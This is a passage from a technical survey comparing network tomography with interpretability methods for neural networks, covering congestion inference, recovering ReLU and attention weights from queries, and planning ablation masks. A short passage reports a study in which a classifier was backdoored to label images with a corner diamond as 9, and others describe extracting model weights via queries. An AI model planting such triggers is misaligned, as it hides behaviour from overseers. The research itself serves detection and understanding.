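All the algorithms did poorly on the provider's real map of about 2,000 links and 1,500 paths, even with simulated congestion at random places. They found as few as 68% of the congested links, and up to 47% of the links they flagged were not congested. The provider had discarded most of the traceroutes because they were incomplete or inconclusive, so few of the remaining paths crossed. This lowered the rank of the equations and made the algorithms guess more often.

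Ghita's group concluded that the provider should take on the easier task of estimating how often each link or set of links is congested over several hours. These estimates can be accurate under weaker assumptions, and they are enough to show that another network performs badly most of the time. But they can't explain a particular outage. A link that is congested 1% of the time may be the one that failed a minute ago, and an algorithm that relies on long-run frequencies will tend to pick a less reliable link instead.

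Errors of this kind can matter outside engineering. Measurement Lab, or M-Lab, runs servers that let volunteers test their internet speed. In 2014, its researchers used 18 months of these tests to infer congestion between large US internet providers and the networks that carry traffic to them. A public comment on AT&T's merger with DirecTV then cited their report in support of strict conditions on AT&T. The researchers had looked for speeds that fell at busy times of day. If tests from one network to a provider slowed but tests from another network to the same provider did not, they attributed the slowdown to the connection between the first network and the provider.

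Sundaresan, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Inferring Internet Congestion Using Throughput Measurements*, identify three assumptions behind this conclusion. The congestion must not be inside either network, the two networks must connect directly, and all the links between them must behave alike. They considered the first assumption plausible but could not test it. To test the others, they matched M-Lab's speed tests from May 2015 with traceroutes.

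Overall, 82% of the routes went directly from the server's network to the customer's provider. The share was 96% for Comcast and 91% for AT&T, but only 39% for Cox, 37% for Charter and 6% for Windstream. For the last three, most tests crossed at least one other network that could have caused the slowdown.

Even a direct connection between two networks often consisted of many links. Tests from one server in Atlanta reached AT&T over 14 links. The busiest was in Atlanta, with 2,395 tests, but 820 tests crossed a link in Washington and 770 crossed one in New York. Combining results from these links could hide congestion in one city or attribute it to all three. Tests from the same server to Cox used 39 links, though many of these were parallel links from the same router, which are more likely to behave alike.

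M-Lab's servers also had limited coverage. By 2017, they could test between 0.4% and 9% of the connections between the US providers studied and other networks, and they could not reach between 79% and 90% of the connections on routes to popular websites. Sundaresan and colleagues showed that researchers often could not use the speed tests to locate congestion without knowing the route of each test. Their results do not show that the connections were free of congestion, and they did not set out to refute M-Lab's conclusions.

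### Why data centres are easier

Data centres also split traffic over many parallel routes, but one operator owns the whole network, knows its layout and can choose a probe's route. In the layered networks that *NetBouncer* was built for, only one route leads from a server up to a given top switch, so naming the switch determines the whole path.

Even then, solving the equations directly gives false alarms. Tan and colleagues describe three paths across a bad link with measured pass rates of 0.43, 0.41 and 0.39. Ordinary least squares explains the small differences by assigning a loss of 3.5% to a second link that is actually good. *NetBouncer* instead minimises

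$$\sum_{\text{paths}}\Big(y_j-\prod_{i\in j}x_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{\text{links}}x_i(1-x_i)$$

where yⱼ is the measured pass rate of path j and xᵢ the estimated pass rate of link i. The second term is zero for a link that delivers everything or nothing, and positive in between. It therefore discourages the method from spreading small amounts of loss over many good links.

In simulations with 82,900 links, of which 1% were faulty, *NetBouncer* missed no faulty links and flagged no good ones. When the researchers turned off its separate check for broken switches, it missed an average of 164 faulty links. All the paths through a broken switch are bad, so many solutions fit the measurements, and the extra term favours one with too few faulty links. These results probably overstate the system's accuracy, because the cutoff for a good link was exactly the highest loss rate simulated for good links.

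*NetBouncer*'s record in Microsoft's data centres is more convincing because operators could check its reports with further probes. In one case, an automatic repair service shut down a link that *NetBouncer* had reported, which raised the measured loss on the link from 60% to 100%. An engineer who didn't know about the shutdown might have thought the fault was getting worse. *NetBouncer* analyses its probes every five minutes and is not meant to catch faults that disappear between probes.

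*007* (Arzani, Ciraci and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that runs entirely on the servers and looks for the cause of problems on individual connections. During two months in a large data centre, it detected every problem that the existing monitoring tools found and some they missed. In *Flock*, Harsh (2023) considers earlier methods either too slow for the largest networks or not accurate enough, and reports better results from a faster probabilistic method in simulations and on test hardware.

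### Predicting paths without knowing the routes

Some recent methods train a neural network to predict path measurements instead of solving for links. Ma, Zhang and Srivatsa (2020) introduced one such system, NeuTomography, in *Neural Network Tomography*. Its only inputs are pairs of endpoints and the measured performance between them, and it predicts the performance between unmeasured pairs. The researchers chose this goal partly because an engineer who knows every link's delay still can't calculate the delay of a new path without knowing which links the routers will use. On real network data, with 30% of pairs measured, the average error was as low as 2%.

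DeepNT, which Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025) present in *Network Tomography with Path-Centric Graph Neural Network*, also makes use of an incomplete or partly wrong map. To predict the delay between two nodes, it:

1. samples several possible paths between them from its current map;
2. combines learned descriptions of the nodes on each path into a description of the pair;
3. predicts the delay from that description.

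During training, the method adjusts the map as well as the predictions. It favours maps with few links that still connect the nodes known to be able to reach each other. It also penalises predictions in which the delay from u to v is longer than the delay from u to z plus the delay from z to v, since this can't happen if traffic takes the best available route.

Hu and colleagues tested it on maps in which they had replaced 20% of the links with false ones. The table gives the average percentage error for metrics that add up along a path, such as delay.

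| Data | Pairs measured | NeuTomography | DeepNT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet | 10% | 81% | 69% |
| Internet | 30% | 73% | 58% |
| Artificial networks | 10% | 36% | 25% |
| Artificial networks | 30% | 30% | 19% |

DeepNT was consistently better, but an error of 58% is still too large for many purposes. NeuTomography's error was 2% in its own tests and 73% here, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the network and on which pairs the engineer measures. Route changes affect both methods, since a model trained on the old routes can't account for a new one until it gets new measurements.

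Neither method identifies the links in general. NeuTomography can predict a link's delay if both ends of the link are endpoints in the data and traffic between them uses that link, but it can't do this for links to routers that never appear as endpoints. DeepNT produces a map, which looked closer to the true map than NeuTomography's did in a test with 1,000 nodes. However, the comparison groups the nodes into blocks of 50, which is too coarse to show whether individual links are right. Hu and colleagues also prove that DeepNT's predictions approach the true values as the share of measured pairs approaches 100%, but the theorem covers only values for pairs of nodes. In the fork, a model could predict the delays from A to B and from A to C perfectly, and the three link delays would still be unknown.

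## What inputs and outputs alone reveal about a model's insides

Someone who can predict all of a neural network's outputs may still know very little about its components. Results on computer networks apply to neural networks only where the two correspond, and some of the correspondences are much closer than others.

| Computer network | Model | Match | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link | Component | Approximate | Links exist before anyone measures them, but researchers choose how to divide a model into components. |
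| Probe | One run | Approximate | A probe crosses only the links on its path, while a run normally uses the whole model. |
| Routing matrix | Mask design, with one row per intervention and one column per component | Exact, as algebra | Rank and null space work the same way in both. |
| Monitor | Point of access | Approximate | Probes have to travel between monitors, but a researcher with internal access can read or change any activation directly. |
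| Path total | Change in the output | Approximate | Delays always add up along a path, but the effects of components may not. |
| Independent links | Independent components | False | Later components use the output of earlier ones. |

A mask is the list of components that a researcher changes together in one run, and it corresponds to a path in network tomography. If the researcher changes heads 2 and 5, the mask's row in the matrix has a 1 in the columns for those heads. If effects add, the change in the output is the sum of the two heads' effects. Unlike a path, a mask can include components that aren't connected. But if every mask includes both heads or neither, the researcher can't separate their effects, however many runs there are.

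### Three levels of access

What a researcher can measure depends on the level of access:

1. With inputs and outputs only, the researcher chooses what goes into the model and sees what comes out. People who use a company's model over the internet have this level of access at most.
2. With access to forward runs, the researcher can also record activations and change them partway through the computation. Ablation and patching need this level.
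3. With gradients, the researcher can calculate how fast the output would change in response to a tiny change in each component.

Erramilli points out that for tiny changes, there are no equations to solve, because a single backward pass computes the gradient, which gives every component's effect directly. It is as if one probe could measure the delay of every link. However, the gradient doesn't show how much the effect of a larger change, such as an ablation, will differ from this estimate.

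Recording activations cannot replace changing them, because a model may contain information it does not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can encode linguistic properties their task does not require.

### Weights that act only through their product

Some weights cannot be identified from inputs and outputs alone, even in a very small network. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the output is always six times the input. The weights could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, and no input would distinguish the two. Engineers have the same problem in network tomography when two links always appear together on the paths they measure. They can identify only the product of the two links' pass rates.

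Attention heads contain a larger version of this ambiguity. A head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix to get a "query" and by another to get a "key". The attention from one token to another depends on the product of the first token's query and the second token's key. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys therefore leaves the attention unchanged, as do many other, more complicated adjustments.

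In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) calculates how much redundancy this causes. In a layer with a single full-sized head, half of the query and key weights are redundant. If the layer divides the same width among H heads, the share falls to 1/(2H), which is about 4% for the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small. Rotary position encoding, a common way to represent how far apart two tokens are, reduces the redundancy further because it puts a different rotation between the two matrices for each distance, so fewer adjustments leave all the products unchanged. Adding a path to a routing matrix can likewise shrink its null space.

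This redundancy does not matter to someone looking for a circuit, because all the equivalent matrices give the same attention on every input.

### How a kink reveals a hidden unit

Nonlinear units make more of a network identifiable. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with one hidden unit:

$$f(x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(bx+c)$$

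The graph of a network with one hidden unit, a relu(bx + c), has a kink at x = −c/b, where the unit switches on or off. Suppose the output is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. The kink reveals the hidden unit and shows that c = −2b, and the slope shows that ab = 6. The network could still be 3 relu(2x − 4) or 6 relu(x − 2), because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

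The outputs of several linear hidden units add up to one straight line, so the researcher cannot tell how many units there are. ReLU units normally each add a separate kink, which lets the researcher count them and work out the size of each unit's contribution from the change in slope at its kink.

A kink does not show on which side the unit is active. The function 3 relu(2x − 4) is identical to 3 relu(4 − 2x) + 6x − 12, so the researcher has to work out the active side from the rest of the network.

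If the network has two inputs, each first-layer unit switches along a straight line in the plane. The equation of that line gives the unit's weights and bias, up to their sign and scale. Second-layer units switch along lines that bend. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = relu(x₁) and h₂ = relu(x₂), and a second-layer unit computes relu(h₁ + 2h₂ − 4). When both inputs are positive, this unit switches along the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4. When x₁ is negative, h₁ is zero and the line becomes x₂ = 2. The boundary is horizontal up to x₁ = 0 and then has a slope of −1/2, which shows that the second incoming weight is twice the first.

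### Recovering a whole ReLU network

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned this geometry into a method. They proved that, with negligible exceptions, a unit's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. If two boundaries cross and one of them bends, the one that bends belongs to the deeper unit. The method has the following steps:

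1. Search along long lines through the input space for points where the slope of the output changes.
2. Test nearby inputs to find the direction of the boundary at each point.
3. Check whether the boundary continues straight far away. If it does, it belongs to a first-layer unit.
4. Follow the other boundaries to where they cross known ones, and calculate the weights from the bends.
5. Repeat for each further layer.

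A ReLU network's inputs and outputs can reveal its number of layers and units, as well as its weights and biases, up to two kinds of change that never affect the function. These are reordering the units within a layer, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders, but they all describe the same mechanism with different labels. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) therefore treats networks that differ only in these two ways as equivalent.

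The proof assumes that the network is fully connected, that the researcher can obtain exact outputs for any input, and that the output's slope changes whenever a unit switches on or off. It also assumes that the boundaries of any two connected units cross somewhere. This last assumption can fail in ordinary networks. If one unit is always off when the next one is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect the output. The weight then can't be identified, just as network tomography can't measure a link that no probe crosses.

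In experiments, the method very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, including networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. It also recovered all but a small fraction of the weights in the second layer of two-layer networks. These networks were tiny, and the layers not being varied had only ten units each.

*Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* by Phuong and Lampert (2020) studies whether a network's function determines its weights, but doesn't offer a practical method for recovering them. It covers networks with one output whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, Phuong and Lampert proved that at least one network's function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. They compare that network only with others of the same architecture and exclude some degenerate cases.

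This theorem guarantees that at least one identifiable network exists for each architecture, but not that any particular trained network is identifiable. Phuong and Lampert built their example so that enough boundaries bend where they cross others to show which layer each belongs to. In a network where few boundaries cross, a straight one could come from almost any layer. According to *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022), the amount of redundancy varies with the weights, even within one architecture.

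### Recovering attention heads

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified attention head that outputs a single number. The head's outputs determine both the product of its query and key matrices and the weights that turn the tokens into an output, unless those output weights are all zero.

In the simplest case, each token is a single number. Let w be the product of the query and key weights and v the output weight. If the only token is 1, it gets all the attention, so the output is v, say 2. If the researcher then enters the tokens 2 and 1, the output is a weighted average of 4 and 2. An output of 3.5 means the first token got 75% of the attention. The ratio of the two shares, 3 to 1, equals eʷ, so w is about 1.1. For tokens with d numbers each, the method takes about d² queries.

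When an attention layer has several heads, the researcher sees only the sum of their outputs. Two heads with the same query–key product always distribute their attention in the same way, so only the sum of their output weights can be identified. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) merges such heads, discards any group whose output weights add up to zero, and recovers all the remaining heads, though not their order.

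To separate the heads, the researcher enters one distinctive token followed by m copies of another. The distinctive token changes the output by

$$R(m)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{c_h\,r_h}{m+r_h}$$

where rₕ is the ratio of head h's attention on the distinctive token to its attention on one of the copies, and cₕ is the amount by which the two tokens' values differ for that head. As m increases, each head's term shrinks at its own rate, and 2H different values of m are enough to determine all the terms. Further queries with sums of the chosen vectors show which terms belong to the same head. With 8 heads and 128 numbers per token, the procedure takes 524,273 queries to recover 132,096 parameters.

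The theorem assumes exact outputs, and in practice the method needs nearly exact ones. When the outputs had 180 digits, it recovered every head in every test. Kim and Kim also rounded the outputs to double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, while keeping the rest of the calculation at high precision. With three numbers per token, the method then succeeded in 99 of 100 tests on models with two heads, in one of 100 with four heads and in none with eight. So weights can be identifiable in theory even when ordinary outputs are far too imprecise for the method to recover them.

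The heads that this method merges or discards could still matter to someone studying the mechanism. For example, two heads might have identical attention patterns and exactly opposite outputs. The model would then behave as if neither existed, but ablating only one could change the model's output considerably.

### Why these results do not cover large transformers

The theorems don't cover most of what makes a large transformer complicated. The ReLU results are for fully connected networks, and the recovery method relies on kinks, which networks with smooth activation functions don't have. Rolnick and Körding expect their method to extend to networks with layer-skipping connections, like those in a transformer's residual stream. But the size of each bend would then depend on every path between the two units.

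The attention theorems cover a single layer, followed at most by a simple ReLU block. The researcher must also know the token dimension and at least an upper limit on the number of heads. In a large transformer, the first layer's output passes through many more layers before the model produces an output that an outside observer can see.

The theorems also assume far more control than users of a language model have. The researcher can enter any list of real numbers, but a user can enter only tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gets back rounded scores or just text. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that a model's owner could defeat their method simply by adding noise to the outputs. According to Bhattamishra and colleagues, researchers have extracted only limited information from a commercial language model, such as its width and its embedding matrix, which represents tokens as vectors.

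Even a model's function is hard to establish, because nobody can test every input. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond in one corner as the digit 9. Comparing the classifier's outputs on clean images before and after this training did not reveal the change. The researchers detected it with a measure that compares functions directly from the weights and ignores reorderings and rescalings, but the measure works only for networks that use multiplication in place of the usual nonlinear functions.

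### Two mechanisms with the same behaviour

Even unlimited, perfectly accurate data about a system's behaviour might not reveal its mechanism. He and colleagues demonstrated this with two small systems whose units are either on or off. One is a recurrent network, in which four units feed back into one another. Each unit switches on if an odd number of the other three were on at the previous step. The units are noisy and follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85.

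The other system is a chain with no feedback, in which each unit after the first copies the one before it with probability 0.697. In both systems, the input is the state of unit 1. The output comes two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network and unit 3 of the chain.

In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output through all three of the other units. The starting state of each of those units enters the result twice and cancels out, because adding the same number twice never changes whether a total is odd. What remains is the input, with noise added at four points. If p is the probability that a unit follows its rule, then 2p − 1 is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a coin toss. Multiplying these values gives the reliability of the whole system:

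$$0.56\times0.60\times0.66\times0.70\approx0.155\approx0.394\times0.394$$

The left side describes the recurrent network, and the right side describes the chain's two copying steps. So in both systems the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, regardless of the other units' starting states. No number of trials with this input and output can provide evidence about which system produced the data.

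Recording internal units makes the chain and the recurrent network easy to tell apart. One step after the start, unit 2 of the chain depends only on unit 1, while unit 2 of the recurrent network also depends on units 3 and 4. He and colleagues calculated that, if the recurrent network was the true system, recording a single internal unit would give odds of 20 to 1 in its favour after about 17 trials on average. Recording all four units would take about four trials. Both figures assume a sensor that gives the wrong reading in 10% of trials.

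The two systems match only at a delay of two steps, so a researcher who could also observe the output after one step or three could tell them apart without looking inside. But He and colleagues proved that for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a feed-forward network that produces the same output at that delay. The feed-forward network contains a separate copy of all the recurrent network's units for the starting state and for each step, so matching a four-unit network at a delay of two steps takes twelve units.

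Training can also produce such differences, as it did in the ten runs of one language model. He and colleagues found the same in 30 small recurrent networks that learned to report whether a sequence of six binary digits contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

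Recording only some of a system's units can leave a similar ambiguity. In a five-unit version of the recurrent network with two unrecorded units, the data depend on those two units only through the product of their values of 2p − 1. Values of 0.40 and 0.80 therefore give the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64, however long the recording lasts. The same problem arises in network tomography when two links always appear together. Setting one of the unrecorded units to a chosen state once makes the two cases distinguishable.

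These examples are consistent with the theorems about recovering weights. Those theorems start from a limited set of possible mechanisms, such as fully connected ReLU networks whose boundaries cross, and show that only one of them fits the outputs. The recurrent network and the chain have different designs, and their behaviour at the chosen delay fits both designs. Behaviour can determine a model's function on the tested inputs, and also its weights if the researcher knows enough about the design and the outputs are precise enough. But it cannot show which of several mechanisms with the same function a model uses.

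## Planning interventions inside a model as measurements

A researcher who can change a model's components has to decide which ones to change in each run, and by how much. Trying every combination is impractical, since a model with 1,024 attention heads has more than 500,000 pairs alone. Erramilli treats the choice as a tomography problem. The set of changes made in a run, called a mask, gives one equation about the unknown effects of the components, and the researcher looks for masks that make the equations solvable.

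### From one intervention to an equation

Let h be a model's activations on a prompt and f(h) the output of interest, such as a logit difference. For each component i, the researcher picks a direction dᵢ in which to change the activations. In patching, this direction points from the component's current output to its output on another prompt. The mask gives each component a coefficient aᵢ, usually 1 for components that change and 0 for the rest. The activations then change by εu, where u = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ and ε scales the change.

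A Taylor expansion splits the effect on the output into two parts:

$$f(h+\varepsilon u)-f(h)=\varepsilon\,\nabla f(h)\cdot u+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,u^{\top}Hu$$

The gradient ∇f(h) is the rate at which the output changes with each activation. H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point along the push, and it measures how those rates change on the way. Let xᵢ = ∇f(h)·dᵢ be the effect of component i. Dividing by ε gives

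$$\frac{f(h+\varepsilon u)-f(h)}{\varepsilon}=\sum_i a_i x_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,u^{\top}Hu$$

The sum has the same form as a path's total delay. Averaging over prompts and stacking the equations for several masks gives

$$\tilde y=Ax+w$$

The rows of A are the masks, and x is the effect map, which lists the unknown effects. The letter w stood for the link values in the network equations, but here it stands for everything the linear prediction leaves out.

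The equation doesn't assume that the model is linear, because w can be as large as it needs to be. It is only useful when w is small, and Erramilli proves a limit on its size for any one mask:

$$|w|\le\frac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2+\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon}+\nu$$

The first term comes from curvature, and L is the largest curvature near the starting point. This term grows with the size of the push, because a larger push moves the model further from the point where the researcher took the gradient. The second term comes from any error τ in the measured difference f(h + εu) − f(h), for example from rounding. Dividing by a small ε magnifies that error. The last term, ν, is the sampling error from using a limited number of prompts. Running the same prompts with and without the intervention cancels much of the variation between prompts.

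Suppose a push of size ε on one head changes the logit difference by 2ε − 0.5ε², because later layers saturate. The head's local effect is 2, but a push of size 1 gives an estimate of 1.5. A push of 0.1 gives 1.95, which is much closer. If the measured difference can be off by 0.02, however, dividing by 0.1 turns this into an error of up to 0.2. The worst-case error is 0.5ε + 0.02/ε, which is smallest at ε = 0.2. In general, the best size is

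$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{L\kappa^2}}$$

where κ² is the largest average value of ‖u‖² among the masks in use. Erramilli offers this as a guide and did not use it to choose the settings in the experiments.

The formula applies when a researcher wants the local effect. Finding out what happens when a head is removed requires the full push, so it makes more sense to define xᵢ as the effect of changing component i alone by the full amount. Curvature along that single change is then part of xᵢ, and the error comes from effects that aren't additive when several components change together.

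### The mask affects the error

Every probe of a model is an intervention, so the choice of A also changes w. In a computer network, by contrast, a light probe barely disturbs the links it crosses.

If a mask changes ten heads instead of one, and their directions have equal length and are at right angles, ‖u‖² is ten times as large, and so is the upper bound on the curvature error. If the directions all point the same way, both are a hundred times as large. The researcher can divide each coefficient by √10 to keep ‖u‖ the same as for one head in the right-angle case, but each head then contributes only about a third as much to the response and is harder to distinguish from noise. Repeating a mask on more prompts reduces the sampling error but not the curvature error.

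An intervention can also create a route that the model does not normally use, as if a network probe added a link between two routers and then measured its delay. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the patched direction has two parts. The first correlates with the concept under study but has no connection to the output. The second affects the output but is normally inactive. Patching transfers a signal from the first part to the second, which changes the model's answer.

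The unknowns also depend on the intervention, because patching in activations from a different prompt changes the directions dᵢ and therefore the effect map. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Beyond Patching* that different contrast prompts for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits. They propose replacing contrast prompts with paraphrases of a single prompt, and looking for directions that the model's weight gradients share across the paraphrases. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the researcher still has to choose the paraphrases and the output to measure.

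### One component at a time, or all at once

Several common methods fit into the equation as different choices of A:

| Method | Rows of A | What it estimates | Cost for n components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-at-a-time patching | A single 1 in each row | The effect of fully changing each component alone | n interventions per prompt |
| Attribution patching | The same, for extremely small pushes | The local effect of each component | One backward pass per prompt |
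| Subset masks | Several nonzero entries in each row | Effects that together predict joint changes | Fewer than n interventions if few effects are large |

With one-at-a-time patching, A is the identity matrix, so there are no equations to solve. But a researcher who stops before testing every component could miss the only one that matters.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching an activation by multiplying the gradient by the change that patching would make to that activation. Many researchers use it in place of real patching because it takes less compute. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two on connections between components. The gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were on average about twice as large.

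Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components in each combination, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the real effects.

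Their correction adds the curvature term from the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the full change to the component. This takes one extra backward pass, without computing the whole matrix H. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 3%. On the same task in another small model, Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%.

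The ratio of the correction to the original estimate also helps identify unreliable estimates. In Pythia-410M, a ratio above 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

### Correcting gradients with a few real interventions

A researcher can also check gradients against real interventions. If the gradient predicts effects of 1.0 and 0.6 and the measured effects are 0.7 and 0.42, multiplying the whole effect map by 0.7 corrects both. If the measured effects are 0.7 and 0.9, no single factor will work. Erramilli calls the number of correction factors needed the "calibration dimension", which is zero if the gradient predicts well enough, one if a single factor is enough, and higher if, for instance, different groups of heads need their own factors.

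Erramilli tested this on a small transformer trained on sequences from two random processes with hidden states. The components were 32 combinations of layer and token position. Erramilli scored predictions by R², the share of the variation in the responses that they explained, on masks not used for fitting.

| Size of push | Gradient alone | Gradient with one correction factor | Sparse fit to real interventions |
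| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

At the larger size the model saturated, so the gradient predicted responses that were too strong. A single correction factor removed most of this error. Eight interventions were enough to estimate the factor and reach an R² of 0.948, whereas the sparse fit in the table used 72 masks. These results are for one small model, and some test sets showed a gap that a single factor could not close.

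Rescaling the whole map by a single positive factor also can't correct errors in ranking, because it leaves the components in the same order. Zhang and Wang found that a head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest real effect on the name task but ranked only 27th by its gradient, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, add a correction instead of multiplying by one. For each layer, they:

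1. estimate the effect of every neuron from the gradient;
2. patch a small sample of neurons chosen from across the ranking, and take the median error of their gradient estimates;
3. patch the neurons with the largest estimates, using the rest of a budget of 256 interventions;
4. add the median error to the estimates of all the neurons they did not patch.

On the language model Gemma-2-9B, this reduced errors by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the largest estimates alone nearly doubled the average error on two of three tasks.

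They also tried learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts. This reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on fact completion, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. The earlier measurements mainly covered cases where a head's estimated effect was large, and the errors in those cases did not predict the average well.

### Changing several components at once

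Gradients are not always available, and some outcomes have no useful gradient, such as whether a model's written answer to a maths problem is correct. Patching several components per run can then save many runs when only a few components matter.

Suppose a model has six components, and a researcher measures three masks:

| Components changed | Fall in the logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.0 |
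| 2, 3, 6 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 2.0 |

If only one component has an effect, it must be component 5, because no other component is in both of the masks that lowered the logit difference. Each component belongs to a different combination of masks, so three runs are enough to identify any single large effect. Patching one component at a time would take six runs.

Components 1 and 4 could also produce these results if each had an effect of 2.0. Compressed sensing selects the sparser explanation, component 5. A fourth mask with components 1 and 4 would test this choice, since it should give 0 if component 5 is responsible and 4.0 if the other two are.

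The other components do not need to have effects of exactly zero. If each of them had an effect of 0.1, the three results would be 2.2, 0.3 and 2.2. The researcher would still pick component 5 but estimate its effect as 2.2 instead of 2.0.

Effects of opposite sign are more of a problem. Suppose component 5 still has an effect of 2.0, but component 1 has an effect of −2.0, meaning that changing it raises the logit difference. The two cancel in the first mask, and the results become 0, 0 and 2.0. Component 4 alone would explain these results, although it has no effect. Loss and delay on a computer network can't cancel like this, so if a path is good, all its links are too. In a model, components in a mask may have effects even if changing them together leaves the output unchanged.

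Erramilli compared subset masks with one-at-a-time patching on the small transformer with 32 components. The four largest effects accounted for 98.4% of the sum of the squared effects, so the map was close to sparse. Orthogonal matching pursuit needed 12 masks to reach an R² of 0.935 on new masks, and its estimates correlated at 0.989 with the effects measured one at a time. Ridge regression, which does not assume that most effects are near zero, needed 32 masks to reach 0.933, so it saved nothing over patching each component separately. The 12 masks do not seem to include those Erramilli used to decide how many components to keep.

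### Finding the attention heads behind an ability

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to six language models with between 512 and 1,920 attention heads. They wanted to find the heads that a model needs for maths, programming, swearing or rhyming. Their method has four steps:

1. Build 100 to 400 masks, each of which sets the output of a small share of the heads to zero, typically 1% to 5%. Every head appears in about the same number of masks.
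2. Run the model with each mask on a small set of test questions, usually 100, and record its score.
3. Use the lasso to estimate how much each head's removal changes the score.
4. Select the five heads whose removal lowers the score most.

Removing those five heads from the full model greatly affected the chosen ability but had little effect on general language tests. The table gives the average fall in percentage points on a set of maths word problems and a set of programming problems.

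| Model | Heads | Maths | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 23 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 41 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 41 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | 32 | 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 61 | 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | 23 | 36 |

Scores on the general tests fell by less than 4 points in every case in the table. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its maths score by about 6 points, compared with 41 for the selected heads. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero lowered the score by 36 points, so the result does not depend much on the type of ablation.

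A greedy search removes each head in turn, keeps the most damaging removal, and repeats the process until it has five heads. On Llama 3.1 8B this takes 5,120 evaluations of the model, about 50 times as many as compressed sensing needed to find the maths heads with 100 masks. Removing the heads found by compressed sensing lowered the maths score by 48 points, compared with 55 for those found by the greedy search. The gap was larger for rhyming, where compressed sensing's heads lowered the score by 35 points and the greedy search's by 59.

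Testing each head once and taking the top five also lowered the maths score by 48 points, and it needs only 1,024 evaluations. Compared with this method, the saving is closer to 10 times. The researcher also has to choose the number of masks and the share of heads to remove. Bair and colleagues recommend trying three values of each, and running all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, so much of the saving depends on knowing suitable settings in advance.

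The method is better at finding the most important heads than at ranking the rest. With 100 masks, it found on average half of the top two maths heads, as ranked by one-at-a-time tests, and a third of the top five. With 300 masks, it found two thirds of the top two and about half of the top five. Weak heads are hard to tell apart because, with 100 questions, one changed answer moves the score by a percentage point. But two of the heads it selected in Llama 3.1 8B account for a fall of 35 points by themselves. Nikankin and colleagues had already found that these two heads attend to the first and second numbers in an arithmetic problem.

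The five selected heads are necessary for the model's maths ability but not sufficient, so they are not a complete circuit for it. When Bair and colleagues kept only those heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. Similarly, cutting a shared link in a computer network can disconnect a receiver, but that link alone can't carry packets all the way from the sender.

### When effects add

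Bair and colleagues assume that the effects of a few heads roughly add, and treat any interaction as noise. This assumption is more reasonable when each mask changes only a few components. On Llama 3.1 8B, their maths masks removed about 20 of 1,024 heads. If 100 random masks each remove that many, the chance that at least one removes both of two particular heads is only about 4%. An interaction between those two heads would therefore rarely affect the fit, but it would also rarely be detectable in the data.

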